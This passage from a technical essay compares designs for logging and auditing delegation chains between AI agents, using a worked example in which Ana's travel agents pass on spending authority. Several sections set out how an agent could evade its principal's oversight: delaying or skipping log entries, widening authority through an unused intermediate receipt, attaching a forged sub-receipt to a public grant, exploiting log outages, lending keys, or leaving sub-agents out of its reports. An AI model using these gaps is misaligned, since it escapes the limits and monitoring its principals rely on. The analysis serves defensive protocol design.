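The rule works with UCAN and with Niyikiza's tokens because each hop produces a separate signed statement that names the giver's and receiver's keys. The payment service can hash each statement and look for proof that it was logged. The signed hop records that Liu and colleagues propose for OAuth would also work. With plain token exchange, the service receives only the last token, so it can't match the earlier ones to log entries.

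With Biscuit, the service could require a proof for each block, but blocks do not correspond one-to-one with hops, so the log could miss one hop and record another twice.

A macaroon has even less to log, because the payment service receives only a list of caveats and one signature. Ana's issuer could still require some contact with the log by adding a third-party caveat that names the log. Nobody could then use the token, or any token made from it, without a discharge from the log.

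The log's operator would learn that somebody wanted to use grant 7731 and when, but not how many agents had held the token, because the caveat is identical in every narrowed copy. Payer could describe its chain when it asked for the discharge, but the operator could not check the description. Planner and Booker could each add another such caveat to mark their hops, but the payment service could not detect that one of them had left it out.

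### Hops stay hidden until somebody uses them

The payment service can only enforce the rule when it receives a request. Suppose Booker signs Payer's grant on Monday and Payer first uses it on Wednesday at 10:02. Either of them could send the grant to the log at 10:01 and get the proof Payer needs to make the payment. The log would not show on Monday or Tuesday that Payer had any authority.

Ana would get a complete record of the hops behind the payment, but very little warning. The service could give her more time by requiring each entry to be at least ten minutes old. A monitor could then alert her in time to cancel. Every new sub-agent would have to wait ten minutes, which might be acceptable for a large transfer but not for a fare search.

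If Booker gave tokens to ten agents and only Payer used one, the log might contain one of the ten hops. Each of the other nine tokens would start to work as soon as somebody logged it, provided it had not expired. Ana can therefore treat the number of logged hops only as a minimum. Honest agents have some reason to log early, because Payer cannot be sure that its token will work until it has the proof, and may refuse a grant that arrives without one. Two agents that want to hide a hop can delay logging it, or avoid the log entirely by having Booker make the payment for Payer.

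### Receipts in Nelson's protocol

The closest existing proposal is Nelson's Delegation Receipt Protocol. In the first version, from April 2026, Nelson wrote that the protocol removed the operator "as a trusted third party". In the latest revision, dated 13 June 2026, Nelson claims only that it reduces reliance on the operator.

A delegation receipt is a document that Ana signs to authorise an agent. It lists the actions she allows, the actions she forbids, the period of validity and a hash of the instructions that the agent's operator has given it. Nelson requires these steps before the agent starts:

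1. The operator shows Ana its instructions and the permissions it wants.
2. Ana reviews them and signs the receipt.
3. Somebody submits the receipt to an append-only log.
4. The log returns a timestamp and an inclusion proof, which Nelson calls the log anchor.
5. The agent may act only after this anchor is confirmed.

Each log entry must contain the receipt's hash, the previous entry's hash, a trusted timestamp, a hash of the submitter's key and a sequence number. These fields do not show what Ana allowed or whether the receipt descends from another. A useful log would also have to store the receipts themselves, and Nelson assumes in a later check that it does.

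The agent itself runs the protocol's 15 checks before each action, whereas under the strict rule the payment service would run them. Nelson acknowledges that a compromised agent program could get a "permitted" result and then ignore the limits. To prevent this, Nelson proposes running the agent in protected hardware and having the operating system's kernel block forbidden operations. The prototype does not yet fully support the protected hardware.

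When Planner delegates to Booker, Planner creates a sub-receipt that contains the parent receipt's identifier. Ana does not have to sign the sub-receipt. Planner can optionally add an "orchestrator signature" covering the identifiers of both receipts.

Check 14 applies only to sub-receipts. In Ana's case, when Booker wants to act, it involves these steps:

1. Retrieve the parent receipt from the log.
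2. Count the hops back to the root receipt, and refuse the action if there are too many.
3. Verify the signature on the parent receipt.
4. Verify the orchestrator signature, if there is one.
5. Confirm that Booker's period of validity is within the parent's.
6. Confirm that the parent permits every action Booker may take, and that Booker's receipt repeats every action the parent forbids.
7. Refuse the action if Booker's receipt permits exactly the same actions as its parent.

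The last step makes the narrowing rule stricter than in the other designs. Planner cannot give Booker the same actions for a shorter time, because Booker's set of actions must be smaller than Planner's. An agent with only one permitted action cannot delegate at all, because the only smaller set is empty. This gives it a reason to lend its credential instead, which the rule does not prevent.

Each permitted action pairs an operation with a resource, such as "write" with "calendar", and has no field for an amount. Planner's operator would have to put the $800 limit into the name of the resource, as with an OAuth scope.

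Nelson recommends a maximum depth of 3 but applies it inconsistently. The root receipt has depth 0. The software that creates receipts must refuse to make one at depth 3, which allows two hops, but check 14 rejects only depths greater than 3, which allows three. Ana's two-hop chain passes under both rules, but an agent that ignored the rule for creating receipts could gain an extra hop.

### What the 15 checks miss

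None of the 15 checks tests whether the receipt being used is in the log. Check 14 retrieves that receipt's parent from the log, so Payer's request would fail if Booker's receipt were missing. But Payer's own receipt could be missing from the log and still pass every check. The last hop, which leads to the payment, is therefore the one that can go unlogged.

Nelson clearly intends the log entry to be checked, since no agent may act before the log confirms its receipt. An informal version of the checks also compares the period of validity with the log's timestamp, but the detailed algorithm uses the current time. A developer who implemented the detailed version exactly would never check the log entry. Adding a check for an inclusion proof of the receipt in use would fix this.

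There is also a problem with the orchestrator signature. Planner signs with its own key, but Check 14 verifies the signature with the public key in the parent receipt. For the first hop, that is Ana's key, from her root receipt. A signature made with Planner's key would therefore fail, while a sub-receipt with no signature would pass. Planner could produce a passing signature only if it had Ana's private key.

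Receipts also have no required field for the receiving agent's key, so Check 14 cannot determine which key belongs to Planner. Suppose Lodger, Ben's hotel agent, finds the identifier of Ana's receipt in a public log. Lodger writes a sub-receipt with that identifier as its parent, permits itself some of the same actions, signs with its own key and leaves out the orchestrator signature. The check on the main signature passes because it uses whatever key the sub-receipt contains. Check 14 also passes, because the parent identifier matches Ana's genuine receipt and Lodger's is narrower.

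A real payment service would probably authenticate agents in other ways, so Lodger might get nothing. But the receipt would give Lodger a claim to Ana's authority that appears valid. To prevent this, each receipt would have to name the receiver's key, as UCAN delegations do, and the signature linking it to its parent would have to be mandatory.

Another gap allows an agent to widen its authority in two steps. Check 14 compares a receipt only with its immediate parent, and Nelson forbids the verifier to run the full checks on earlier receipts. Suppose Ana allows Planner to pay only airlines:

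| Receipt | Permitted payments | Parent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's root receipt | Airlines | None | Valid |
| Receipt A, which Planner creates but never uses | Anyone | Ana's receipt | Would fail if used |
| Receipt B, which Planner gives to a hotel agent | Hotels | Receipt A | Passes |

When the hotel agent acts, the verifier confirms that B is narrower than A but doesn't compare A with its own parent. A monitor could notice the problem because A has to be in the log for B to pass, but the payment would go through first. A verifier that compared every receipt with its parent, all the way to the root, would refuse the payment.

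A ban on delegation has a similar weakness. Ana can forbid delegation in her receipt, and Nelson defines an operation called "delegate" for this. But Check 14 does not test whether the parent had permission to delegate, so an agent that ignored the ban could still create a working sub-receipt.

### Revocation, polling and offline mode

Ana cancels a receipt by signing a revocation and publishing it in the same log. She can cancel only that receipt or its descendants as well. In the second case, which Nelson calls cascade revocation, software goes down through the descendants level by level and marks each one as revoked.

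The software can find only the descendants that somebody has logged. Payer's receipt can work without a log entry, so it can also remain valid after the cascade. Booker could also create a new sub-receipt after Ana had revoked Booker's receipt, because Check 1 looks up only the receipt in use, and Check 14 verifies the parent's signature but not whether Ana has revoked the parent. In UCAN, by contrast, revoking one delegation invalidates every chain that includes it.

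Verifiers learn of revocations by polling the log. Nelson recommends an interval of 60 seconds for real-time systems and 300 seconds for batch work. The default maximum age for saved revocation data is one hour. So Booker could have a minute or more to spend $800 after Ana cancelled, and much longer if its verifier was using old data.

An agent may also verify receipts offline, skipping the revocation check but running the other 14. The parent receipts can come from local storage, so an entire chain could pass without anybody consulting the log. The result must state that the verifier did not check for revocation. Ana can forbid offline verification by setting the `revocationRequired` field in her receipt. But the field defaults to false, and Check 14 does not require a sub-receipt to repeat the parent's setting, so Booker could leave it out of Payer's receipt. The strict design therefore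 reads the logging condition from the root grant alone.

Offline mode also conflicts with another part of the draft, which says that no action may proceed when the verifier cannot establish revocation status.

Nelson describes the software as an alpha prototype and reports 1,305 passing tests. The tests do not settle the problems above, because software can follow the draft exactly and still lack a check that the draft leaves out. Most of these gaps are simple to fix, and a later revision may close them. As written, though, the protocol guarantees neither that every used hop is in the log nor that authority narrows along the whole chain.

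### A general standard for logging signed statements

In Nelson's proposal, each log entry includes the hash of the previous one. This reveals changes to earlier entries, but the log's operator could still delete the newest ones or show different versions to different readers. Nelson therefore recommends sending the log's roots to an independent log that follows SCITT, the IETF's general design for logs of signed statements. In May, Nelson posted the proposal to the SCITT mailing list and asked for feedback.

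SCITT stands for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which the IETF published as a standard in June. Its examples concern software, where a signed statement might be a security report about a program. But the log treats the contents of a statement as opaque, so someone could register a grant of authority in the same way.

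To register Booker's grant to Payer, a client would authenticate itself to the log and submit the signed grant. The client need not be the signer, so Payer could do this itself. The log's software would verify Booker's signature, apply the operator's registration policy, add the grant and return a receipt containing an inclusion proof. The operator must not release a receipt before adding the grant, so the payment service would not have to rely on a promise to add it later. The service could also verify the receipt without contacting the log.

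The registration policy could prevent several of the problems in Nelson's draft. For grants, it might require that:

- the parent grant is already in the log;
- the parent names the key that signed the new grant;
- the new grant permits nothing that its parent does not;
- the new grant has the same subject as the root grant, such as "grant 7731".

The first three conditions would stop Planner from registering receipt A and Lodger from attaching a grant to Ana's. The fourth would let Ana's monitor gather all the hops below her grant, because the subject is a label that groups related statements. Operators must register the policy in the log and keep enough information for auditors to repeat the checks, so anybody with access could test whether the operator had applied the policy.

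This works only if the log's software can read the grants. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a client to register only a hash of a sensitive statement. The software could then verify the signature but not whether Booker had narrowed the authority, so the payment service would have to check that itself.

The log's operator also needs a list of trusted starting points for checking signatures. For web certificates, this is a short list of root authorities. For agents, the operator would need a way to know that a key belongs to Ana. It could then accept Planner's key because Ana's grant names it.

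### AGTP-LOG and the audit architecture

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) applies the same standards to agents' identities under AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents' network traffic. Each platform that creates agents under this scheme runs its own log, called AGTP-LOG, which records only the creation, revocation, suspension, reinstatement and deprecation of agents, not delegations.

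Only the platform that runs the log may submit entries. Hood sees this as a strength because an agent cannot forge or omit its own records. That argument does not hold for offline hops, because the platform learns of one only if an agent reports it. To log these hops, the platform would have to accept reports from the same agents the log is meant to check, and the payment service would have to enforce reporting by refusing any chain with an unlogged hop.

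Hood includes the kind of check missing from Nelson's list. If an agent's identity depends on the log, a verifier must check the agent's inclusion proof before deciding what the agent may do. Ana could use this check to learn which platform had created Booker and whether that platform had since suspended Booker, but not who had given Booker authority.

The draft contains a circular dependency that a log of hops would also have to avoid. A platform must put the log's receipt in an agent's founding document before hashing the document to get the agent's identifier, but the log entry covered by that receipt must already contain the identifier. In SCITT, the receipt sits outside the part of the statement that the signature covers. A hop's proof would likewise have to be sent with the grant but kept outside its signed content.

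*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a record for each delegation that lists the giver, the receiver, the permissions and any limits. An auditing service would register important records with a transparency log before they left the system that produced them, "or as soon as network conditions permit". The exception allows for lost connections, but a payment could go through before its record was public. The records are for later audit, and a service can accept a token without seeing one.

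| Design | What the log records about an agent | Who submits entries | Does an unlogged last hop block the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson | The hash of each receipt | Not specified | Intended, but missing from the checks |
| Hood | The agent's creation and changes in its status | The platform that runs the log | No: the log does not record hops |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Any signed statement that the policy allows | Any client that the operator authorises | Left to services that use the log |
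| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Delegations, actions and changes in authority | An auditing service | No: auditors use the records later |

Nobody appears to run a public log of grants between agents yet. Nelson offers a hosted service alongside the prototype but does not identify a public log. Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe an architecture, but most of its specifications are not yet written. Their proposal and those of Nelson and Hood are individual Internet-Drafts without IETF endorsement. Hood had not posted a newer draft by late August, and the current one expires on 27 November 2026.

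### How many entries the log would need

Suppose people make one million root grants a day. Each agent hires four sub-agents, and this continues for three levels below the agent that received the root grant:

```
first level                4
second level     4 × 4  = 16
third level     4 × 16  = 64
hops per root grant       84
```

That makes 84 million hops a day, or about 970 a second. The root grants alone would need about 12 entries a second. The total depends heavily on how many sub-agents each agent hires:

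| Pattern below each root grant | Hops per root grant | Log entries for hops per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's chain: two hops in a line | 2 | 23 |
| Two sub-agents each, three levels | 14 | 162 |
| Four sub-agents each, two levels | 20 | 231 |
| Four sub-agents each, three levels | 84 | 972 |
| Ten sub-agents each, three levels | 1,110 | 12,847 |

These patterns are illustrative, not measurements. For comparison, Let's Encrypt, the largest web certificate authority, was issuing roughly ten million certificates a day in late 2025. In the case with 84 hops, only a million root grants would produce about eight times as many entries.

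Logging hops only before use would reduce the total. If only 16 of the 64 agents at the third level ever present their tokens, and the agents above them only delegate, the log would need entries for those 16 hops and the hops above them. That makes between 21 and 36 entries, depending on how the 16 are spread across the tree. The log would be shorter because unused hops would stay hidden.

Storing and reading the entries would take more resources than adding them. At Niyikiza's estimate of 1 to 4 kilobytes per token, 84 million grants would take up 84 to 336 gigabytes a day, or about 31 to 123 terabytes a year. Root grants alone, at the same size, would take up 1 to 4 gigabytes a day. An independent monitor, which has to read every entry, would need a constant 8 to 31 megabits a second of bandwidth.

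Few people would do this themselves, so Ana would probably rely on a monitoring company. If entries contained only a hash, a subject and a few other fields, they might take 200 bytes each, or about 17 gigabytes a day for the hops, but then Ana could not read Payer's limit in the log.

The proofs would also make chains larger. A single log with 84 hops for each root grant would contain about 31 billion entries after a year, and each inclusion proof would need up to 35 hashes of 32 bytes. The proofs for Ana's three grants would contain about 3.4 kilobytes of hashes, plus the log's signatures. Since a chain of two or more tokens can already be too large for a web request's header, agents would probably have to send the proofs another way.

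### Delay, outages and working offline

The log's software can add many grants at once, and SCITT allows a log to return receipts later or in batches. If a log signed a new root every second, Payer might wait up to a second for its proof, which is more than a third of the 2.7 seconds that Prakash's test run took.

The delay happens only once for each hop, because Payer can reuse its proof for every payment under the same grant. Ten sub-agents hired at the same time could also share a batch.

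An outage would be more serious. If the log went down, agents with existing proofs could continue, because the payment service can check those proofs without the log. New hops would not work until the log returned. Nelson requires systems to refuse actions when the log is unavailable, even if the operator offers to accept the risk. An agent that wanted to hide a hop could exploit any exception by waiting for an outage or causing one.

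Ana could reduce this risk by listing several logs and letting agents use any of them. If two logs were each down for 0.1 per cent of the year, or nearly nine hours, and their failures were independent, both would be down at once for about half a minute a year. Her monitor would have to read both logs, though, because Booker could choose either.

The rule restricts offline delegation less than it first appears to. Booker could still sign Payer's grant offline, and Payer could submit it to a log once connected. If the payment service is on the internet, Payer needs a connection to reach it anyway, so Payer can usually reach a log too.

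Requiring every hop to be logged hurts systems where the verifier is also offline. On a ship without a connection, an agent might delegate to another agent that needs to use the ship's maintenance system. That system would have to refuse the request, even though every signature was valid. The ship could run its own log, and its systems could accept proofs from it, but the owner ashore would not see the hops until the ship reconnected.

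Token exchange also needs a connection, but it depends on a particular server to approve each token. With a logged chain, Booker does not need permission to delegate, Payer can submit the grant, and any log on Ana's list will do. Companies could also delegate to one another without accounts on each other's authorization servers, which is the strongest reason to prefer the logging rule where agents have reliable connections.

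## Partial visibility: depth limits, boundary logging, reporting on use and privacy

Logging every hop gives Ana the fullest record of her grant, but the log must be very large and running whenever one agent hires another. Four less demanding designs would give her part of that record. She could limit delegation in her root grant, have companies log only the hops between them, have services report the chains they receive, or have each agent report to whoever hired it.

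### Limits on delegation in the root grant

Ana's entry in the log could have three more fields:

```
grant 7731   Ana to Planner
  read calendar, book travel, spend up to $2,000, until Friday 18:00
  may pass authority on    yes
  maximum hops             2
  permitted receivers      Booker's company, Payer's company
```

The token carries the same fields, and the payment service refuses any chain that breaks them. Agents can still delegate offline, and the log needs no extra entries. If the services enforce the limits, Ana can draw these conclusions:

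| Setting | Who could be at the end of a chain that a service accepts |
|---|---|
| May not pass authority on | Planner |
| At most one hop | Planner, or an agent that Planner chose |
| At most two hops, any receiver | Any agent up to two hops from Planner |
| Listed receivers only | Planner, or an agent of a listed company |

A user can't tell from the log whether any hop has happened, because the entry is the same either way. If she signed the grant herself, she already knows its limits. The log helps more when a service issues the root token for her, since she can then find a grant that allows ten hops when she asked for two.

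The designers of SPKI, the 1990s design whose approach UCAN follows, disagreed about such limits. Ellison (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, describes three camps:

- Some wanted no control. A keyholder who may not delegate can still lend out the private key, or run a service that signs requests for someone else. A ban would fail to stop this and might encourage careless handling of keys.
- Some wanted a yes-or-no setting. The US Commerce Department, for example, might have the power to declare encryption software exportable and pass that power to manufacturers. It would want a legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would not let them pass the power on.
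- Some wanted a number, to limit how far a permission could spread. This was SPKI's original design.

The group dropped the numeric depth limit in favor of a yes-or-no permission to delegate because nobody could predict the right depth. A keyholder might need one more level just to create a temporary key for a laptop. A depth limit also leaves the width of the delegation tree unlimited, so it controls the spread of authority only loosely.

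Ellison grants that the case for no control over delegation is logically appealing. The counterargument assumed that people value their private keys too much to lend them, or that hardware will prevent copying. A keyholder could still sign for others, though a lack of network access might make that difficult. These assumptions are weaker for AI agents, which are usually online and often keep their keys in software.

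A yes-or-no setting also gives Ana little control, because once she allows Planner to delegate, Planner decides whether Booker may delegate too. A numeric limit of one hop would let Planner delegate to Booker but stop Booker from delegating to Payer.

Niyikiza uses a numeric depth limit and gives a reason for it. Every extra holder is another party whose choices the payment service has to trust, because a hijacked agent can do harm by narrowing authority. For example, Booker could restrict Payer's token to a fraudulent airline, and the chain would still be valid.

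The laptop problem remains, though. Niyikiza advises separate keys for software that plans and software that calls tools. If Planner followed this advice and its second key delegated to Booker, the chain would already be two hops long, and adding Payer would exceed Ana's limit. Issuers therefore have a reason to set a high limit, but Ana learns little from a high limit.

A list of receivers is more informative, but, like OAuth's `may_act` field, it has to name agents before Planner has determined which ones it needs. A requirement in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) could help with exceptions. This individual Internet-Draft, which the IETF has not endorsed, was last revised on 31 August. It sets out what a solution should do without choosing one.

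Under this requirement, a grant can mark kinds of action that need a person's approval when they are carried out. Later agents can add such marks but cannot remove them. Each approval covers one exact action and works once. If Ana marked any payment by an unlisted company, she would hear of an unexpected agent before the money moved.

Existing systems do not yet do this reliably. Reece includes reports from two outside implementers. One had not managed to pass the mark along the delegation chain, and the other kept it in the receiving service's settings. Reece claims to have implemented the whole list but has not published the details.

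### Logging only the hops between organisations

A company can record hops between its own agents. Reece is concerned about chains that cross companies, because no single organisation observes the whole chain. A rule that required logging only those crossings would be less burdensome than full logging.

Suppose a travel company runs Planner and Booker, and a payments company runs Payer:

1. Each company publishes the public keys of its agents.
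2. Planner delegates to Booker without telling the log.
3. Booker signs a grant for Payer. One of them submits it to the log and gets an inclusion proof.
4. Payer presents the chain. The payment service looks up which company each key belongs to, and requires a proof wherever authority passed from one company to another.

Ana can see that the travel company gave the payments company authority to spend up to $450, but she can't see Planner's grant to Booker. The logged entry refers to Booker's grant, which is not in the log, so the entry must include the label "grant 7731" for Ana to connect it to her own grant.

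The number of log entries saved depends on where in the chain agents delegate to other companies. In the earlier illustration, with four sub-agents per agent and three levels, each root grant led to 84 hops. The log would need four entries if only the first-level hops crossed into other companies, and 64 if only the third-level hops did. Agents could still delegate offline within a company, but a hop to another company would have to reach the log before anyone used it.

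Step 4 is the difficult one. Reece separates the problem of obtaining a company's keys from that of knowing they belong to the real company. Publishing the keys solves the first problem, but the second requires an initial act of trust that no mechanism can remove. A service has to do this only once for each company.

*A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) checks two designs against Reece's first nine requirements. The comparison assumes the two organisations share no operator and have no agreement covering the interaction. PEDIGREE, Rampalli's own design, gives each hop a signed token. The EMILIA Protocol records a named person's approval of an action.

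| Requirement | PEDIGREE | EMILIA |
|---|---|---|
| Authority narrows at every hop | Met if earlier tokens travel with the request | Outside its scope |
| A service can verify an unfamiliar organisation | Conditional | Conditional, with a specified method |
| The presenter proves possession of its key | Left to the network connection | Not covered |
| Records combine into an account of the whole chain | Signed hops | Linked evidence about the action |

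EMILIA's method for unfamiliar organisations is close to what boundary logging needs. An organisation publishes a signed list of its keys on its own site, links each version to the previous one by hash, and can register the list in a transparency log. A service can then check how long the organisation has used those keys and whether its history is consistent.

Rampalli considers this enough for actions with minor consequences. The problem remains open for serious actions between parties with no shared trusted key or logged history. Ana's payment might well be such a case if the payment service had never dealt with the payments company.

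The two designs also show how an investigator could combine separate records. PEDIGREE's chain shows that Payer could spend up to $450, and an EMILIA record shows that a person approved a payment of $430. If both contain the same hash of the payment, the investigator can match them. Rampalli warns that a match does not mean the evidence is sufficient. A match also doesn't show that every company has handed over its records.

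The verdicts cover particular versions of the two designs, one of which is the author's. Rampalli's draft, another individual proposal, dates from 6 July and does not cover Reece's tenth requirement, which is approval.

Reece requires narrowing and proof of possession but only recommends that companies be able to combine their records, so a system could meet every requirement and still leave Ana unable to reconstruct a chain. Asor designed the draft on offline narrowing to meet the narrowing requirement.

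Companies could also move the boundary. If the travel company listed Payer's key as its own, the hop would no longer be logged. The company would then have to answer for what Payer did, which may deter some companies. Similarly, if the rule treated a platform that hosts agents for thousands of customers as one organisation, hops between its customers' agents would go unlogged.

### Services report the chains they receive

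With UCAN or Niyikiza's tokens, the payment service already has the whole chain when it handles Payer's request. It could pass the chain on:

1. Ana's root grant names a log, or an address where she receives reports.
2. Payer presents its chain, and the service verifies it and makes the payment.
3. The service submits the chain, either immediately or in its next batch.
4. Ana's monitor finds the report by its grant label.

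Ana would see Booker, Payer and their limits, even if both hops took place offline. The service could omit a report, but it couldn't invent a hop because it doesn't have the agents' private keys. It would need to submit each chain only once, no matter how many requests the agent made.

The report arrives when the money has moved or is about to, and Ana would learn nothing about tokens that nobody used.

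The service can report only what it receives, and a macaroon or an OAuth impersonation token does not include the delegation chain. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) proposes a field that holds a verifiable list of delegations, which an OAuth service could report.

Someone would have to make services do this. Reporting costs them money and may expose their customers, and they have already completed the request. On the web, browsers can reject a certificate that an authority has failed to log. Here the verifier is the party that might fail to report, and no browser stands behind it to reject the result. There are a few possible sources of pressure:

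- A payment network could require reports in its contracts with banks and merchants.
- Ana's issuer could restrict the root grant to services that have agreed to report. Booker would then have fewer places to shop.
- Disputes could favour customers when a report is missing, so that a payment service with no report for a disputed payment bore the loss.

The last two could work together, and payment networks already have rules about who pays for fraud. It is less clear who would impose such a rule on calendar services. Ana could also notice a missing payment report herself, because a $430 charge would appear on her bank statement, but she has no such statement for calendar reads.

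Reports also conflict with Reece's aim of letting services decide on requests without contacting the organisation where the authority originated. Such contact causes the delay and dependence that Niyikiza objects to in token exchange, and it also tells the originating organisation where and when its agent is active. Reporting in batches avoids the delay and dependence but still discloses the agent's activity. Ana may want that information about her own agents, but if her employer issued the grant, the reports would give the employer a list of services that her agents used.

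A report can also be accurate but misleading. If Booker has Ana's saved login as well as a delegation from Planner, it could pay through the login, and the service would have no delegation chain to report. Reece treats this as outside the scope of any delegation format. A verifier that can't rule out such routes should report that it is indeterminate whether the delegation governed the action.

### Each agent reports to the one that hired it

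Reports could also travel up the chain from agent to agent, without a log. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes this for cases where agent A hires B and B hires C. A has no contract with C, and the two may use different monitoring systems. B may also not want A to know who C is.

In Ana's case, the procedure would be:

1. Booker monitors Payer and writes a short summary of its work. The paper's example has the status of a sub-task, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used.
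2. Booker signs the summary and includes it in its next update to Planner.
3. Planner checks the signature. It does not monitor Payer, and relies on Booker's ability to do so, which a trusted third party could certify.
4. Planner reports to Ana in the same way.

When the job is finished, Booker also gives Planner a signed attestation from Payer. Planner checks Booker's own work, then checks that Booker verified Payer's. Liability follows the contracts, so if Payer causes a loss, Planner's operator claims against Booker's, which can then claim against Payer's. Tomašev and colleagues do not allow an agent to escape responsibility by blaming a subcontractor.

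If the reports included new hops as well as progress, Ana could learn about Payer before it spent anything, and she might also learn about agents that never used their tokens. Booker could delegate offline and report after reconnecting, and no outsider would learn who its suppliers were.

All of this depends on Booker's honesty. If Booker leaves Payer out, Planner has no other source, and every agent below Payer disappears from Ana's view too. The paper offers some incentives. A contract can hold Booker's fee in escrow until Planner has verified the result, and completed jobs can add to Booker's reputation. Planner could refuse to release the fee without attestations from sub-agents, but Booker could claim to have done the work itself.

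The proposal is also inconsistent about secrecy, because its summaries let Booker keep its supplier's identity private, but an attestation signed with Payer's usual key would reveal it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service could supply pseudonymous attestations of progress for tasks with sensitive data. Something similar might let Planner confirm that an approved agent did the work without learning which one.

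They also propose a "liability firebreak" for chains too long for a person to follow. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it in the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. If Booker's company accepted liability, Ana would know whom to claim from without knowing about Payer. If it declined, she would hear about the next step before it happened. They warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without proper checks, so a firebreak at every hop might protect her less.

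Tomašev and colleagues present an untested framework with sketches of possible protocol fields. The framework would work best alongside reports from services. If Booker omitted Payer but the payment service reported the full chain, the mismatch would reveal the omission. Comparing certificate logs with the browser makers' register reveals undisclosed intermediates in the same way.

### What a logged chain exposes

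Full logging, boundary logging and reports from services can all put chains in a public log. Niyikiza warns that even without a public log, a chain that crosses organisations can reveal a lot to whoever receives it:

| Contents of a chain | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|
| Keys of the giver and receiver | Which companies hire which, and how often |
| Position in the chain | How a company divides up its work |
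| Tools and limits | The airline, the highest price and the booking reference |
| The same key in several entries | Which entries concern the same agent |

A rival who read the log for a day could compile the travel company's list of suppliers. For Ana, the booking reference may be the most sensitive detail, since many airlines let anyone with the reference and the passenger's surname open the reservation.

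Niyikiza advises giving chains only to parties that verify them or authorise requests, and protecting stored copies as sensitive data. A public log of readable chains would go against that advice, so the log would have to hide their contents while still letting Ana find an unexpected hop.

### Hashes, and why guessable contents defeat them

The simplest approach is to log only a hash of each grant. Anyone who has the grant can confirm that it is in the log, and nobody can recover the contents from the hash.

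They can guess, however. Suppose an entry is the hash of "Booker to Payer, airline 27, up to $450". An outsider might try 100 possible givers, 100 receivers, 500 airlines and 1,000 whole-dollar amounts:

```
100 × 100 × 500 × 1,000 = 5 billion possible entries
```

A single graphics card can compute that many hashes in seconds. When one matches, the outsider knows what the entry says.

The hash of a complete signed grant is much harder to guess, because it covers a signature that only Booker could have made. Niyikiza's tokens also contain a unique identifier, which is largely random in the recommended format. The danger arises when a log hashes the contents without the signature or hashes each field separately.

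If the log held only hashes, Ana could confirm a hop that Planner had told her about, but she couldn't tell a hop she didn't know about from a stranger's entry. Adding a readable grant label would fix this. She could compare the entries under grant 7731 with the grants Planner had shown her. Any extra entry would be a hop she hadn't been told about, though she would have to ask someone what it permitted. The label should be a random number so that outsiders can't tell it is hers.

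### Salted commitments and selective disclosure

A salted commitment protects guessable contents by hashing them with a long random number, called a salt:

```
entry = hash(salt, contents)
```

An outsider would also have to guess the salt, and a random 128-bit salt has far too many possible values to try. Booker gives the salt to Payer with the grant. Payer gives both to the payment service, which recomputes the entry.

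The salt is passed down the delegation chain, as the authority is, so Ana does not automatically receive it. She could still spot an unexpected hop by counting the entries under a readable label, but she could not read an entry until somebody gave her its salt.

Selective disclosure uses a separate salt for each field, so that a holder can reveal some fields and keep the rest hidden:

```
grant label   7731
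giver         hash(salt 1, Booker)
receiver      hash(salt 2, Payer)
limit         hash(salt 3, $450)
airline       hash(salt 4, airline 27)
booking       hash(salt 5, Q4T9)
```

Payer could give an auditor the first two salts to prove who delegated to whom without revealing the airline or booking. If all the fields shared one salt, revealing it would let the auditor guess the other fields. Some of the OAuth actor-chain profiles similarly control how many earlier agents a recipient can see.

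Here too, the readable label lets Ana spot an unexpected hop. How much she can learn about the hop depends on who agrees to reveal its fields. A payment service could refuse any hop unless its giver and receiver had already been disclosed to Ana, but it would need some proof of the disclosure.

### The dispute over names in certificate logs

Besides the exemption for constrained intermediates, early drafts of Certificate Transparency version 2.0 proposed another way to keep internal server names out of the logs. A certificate authority could hide part of a name, so a certificate for `topsecret.example.com` could appear in the log as `?.example.com`.

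The owner of example.com could still find the entry and see that a certificate existed. An owner with a few certificates could easily check whether it had ordered that one. A company with thousands would have had to match each hidden entry against its own orders, and outside researchers could not have done this for it. Chrome did not accept certificates logged in this form, and the published version 2.0 omits the option.

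Ana's position is closer to the small owner's. She might have two or three hidden entries under a grant and could ask Planner about each. An employer with a million grants would be in the large company's position and would need Planner's records in a form that software could match.

The usual way to keep server names out of the web's public certificate logs is to get a wildcard certificate. A certificate for `*.example.com` covers a company's servers without listing their names, but anyone who steals its key can impersonate any of them. If a grant log published every limit, agents would have the same incentive to hide details by granting broader authority. For example, Booker could hide the airline from rivals by giving Payer authority to pay any airline.

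### Entries that only the principal can find

Even a random label lets outsiders count the hops under one grant. Public-key cryptography can hide the label too:

1. Ana creates a key pair for reading the log and puts the public key in her root grant.
2. To log the hop to Payer, Booker creates a one-time key pair. It combines its one-time private key with Ana's public key to compute a shared secret. Ana can compute the same secret from her private key and Booker's one-time public key.
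3. Booker encrypts the hop with the secret. It logs the encrypted hop, the one-time public key and a short tag computed from the secret.
4. Ana's monitor computes the secret for every entry in the log. Where the tag matches, the entry is hers and she can decrypt it.
5. Booker gives Payer the one-time private key, and Payer passes it to the payment service. The service checks that the entry contains the right hop and uses the reading key from Ana's grant.

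Without step 5, Booker could encrypt the entry for some other key, and Ana would never find it. Step 5 lets her find every hop behind an accepted payment and read its limits. Some cryptocurrencies use this method to hide who receives a payment.

Ana's monitor has to test every entry in the log. At 50 microseconds per entry, 84 million entries a day would take one processor core about 70 minutes. Ana could give her private reading key to a monitoring company, but the company could then read all her entries. If nobody ran the check, an unexpected hop would go unnoticed, because no outsider could recognise it.

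### The designs compared

The table assumes that agents create a token for each hop showing who gave and received the authority, that services follow the rules, and that log entries are readable. Encrypting entries for Ana would keep other log readers from seeing the contents of hops. None of the designs shows Ana that Booker has lent its key to another agent.

| Design | What Ana can see | When | Who else can see it | Does offline delegation survive? |
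|---|---|---|---|---|
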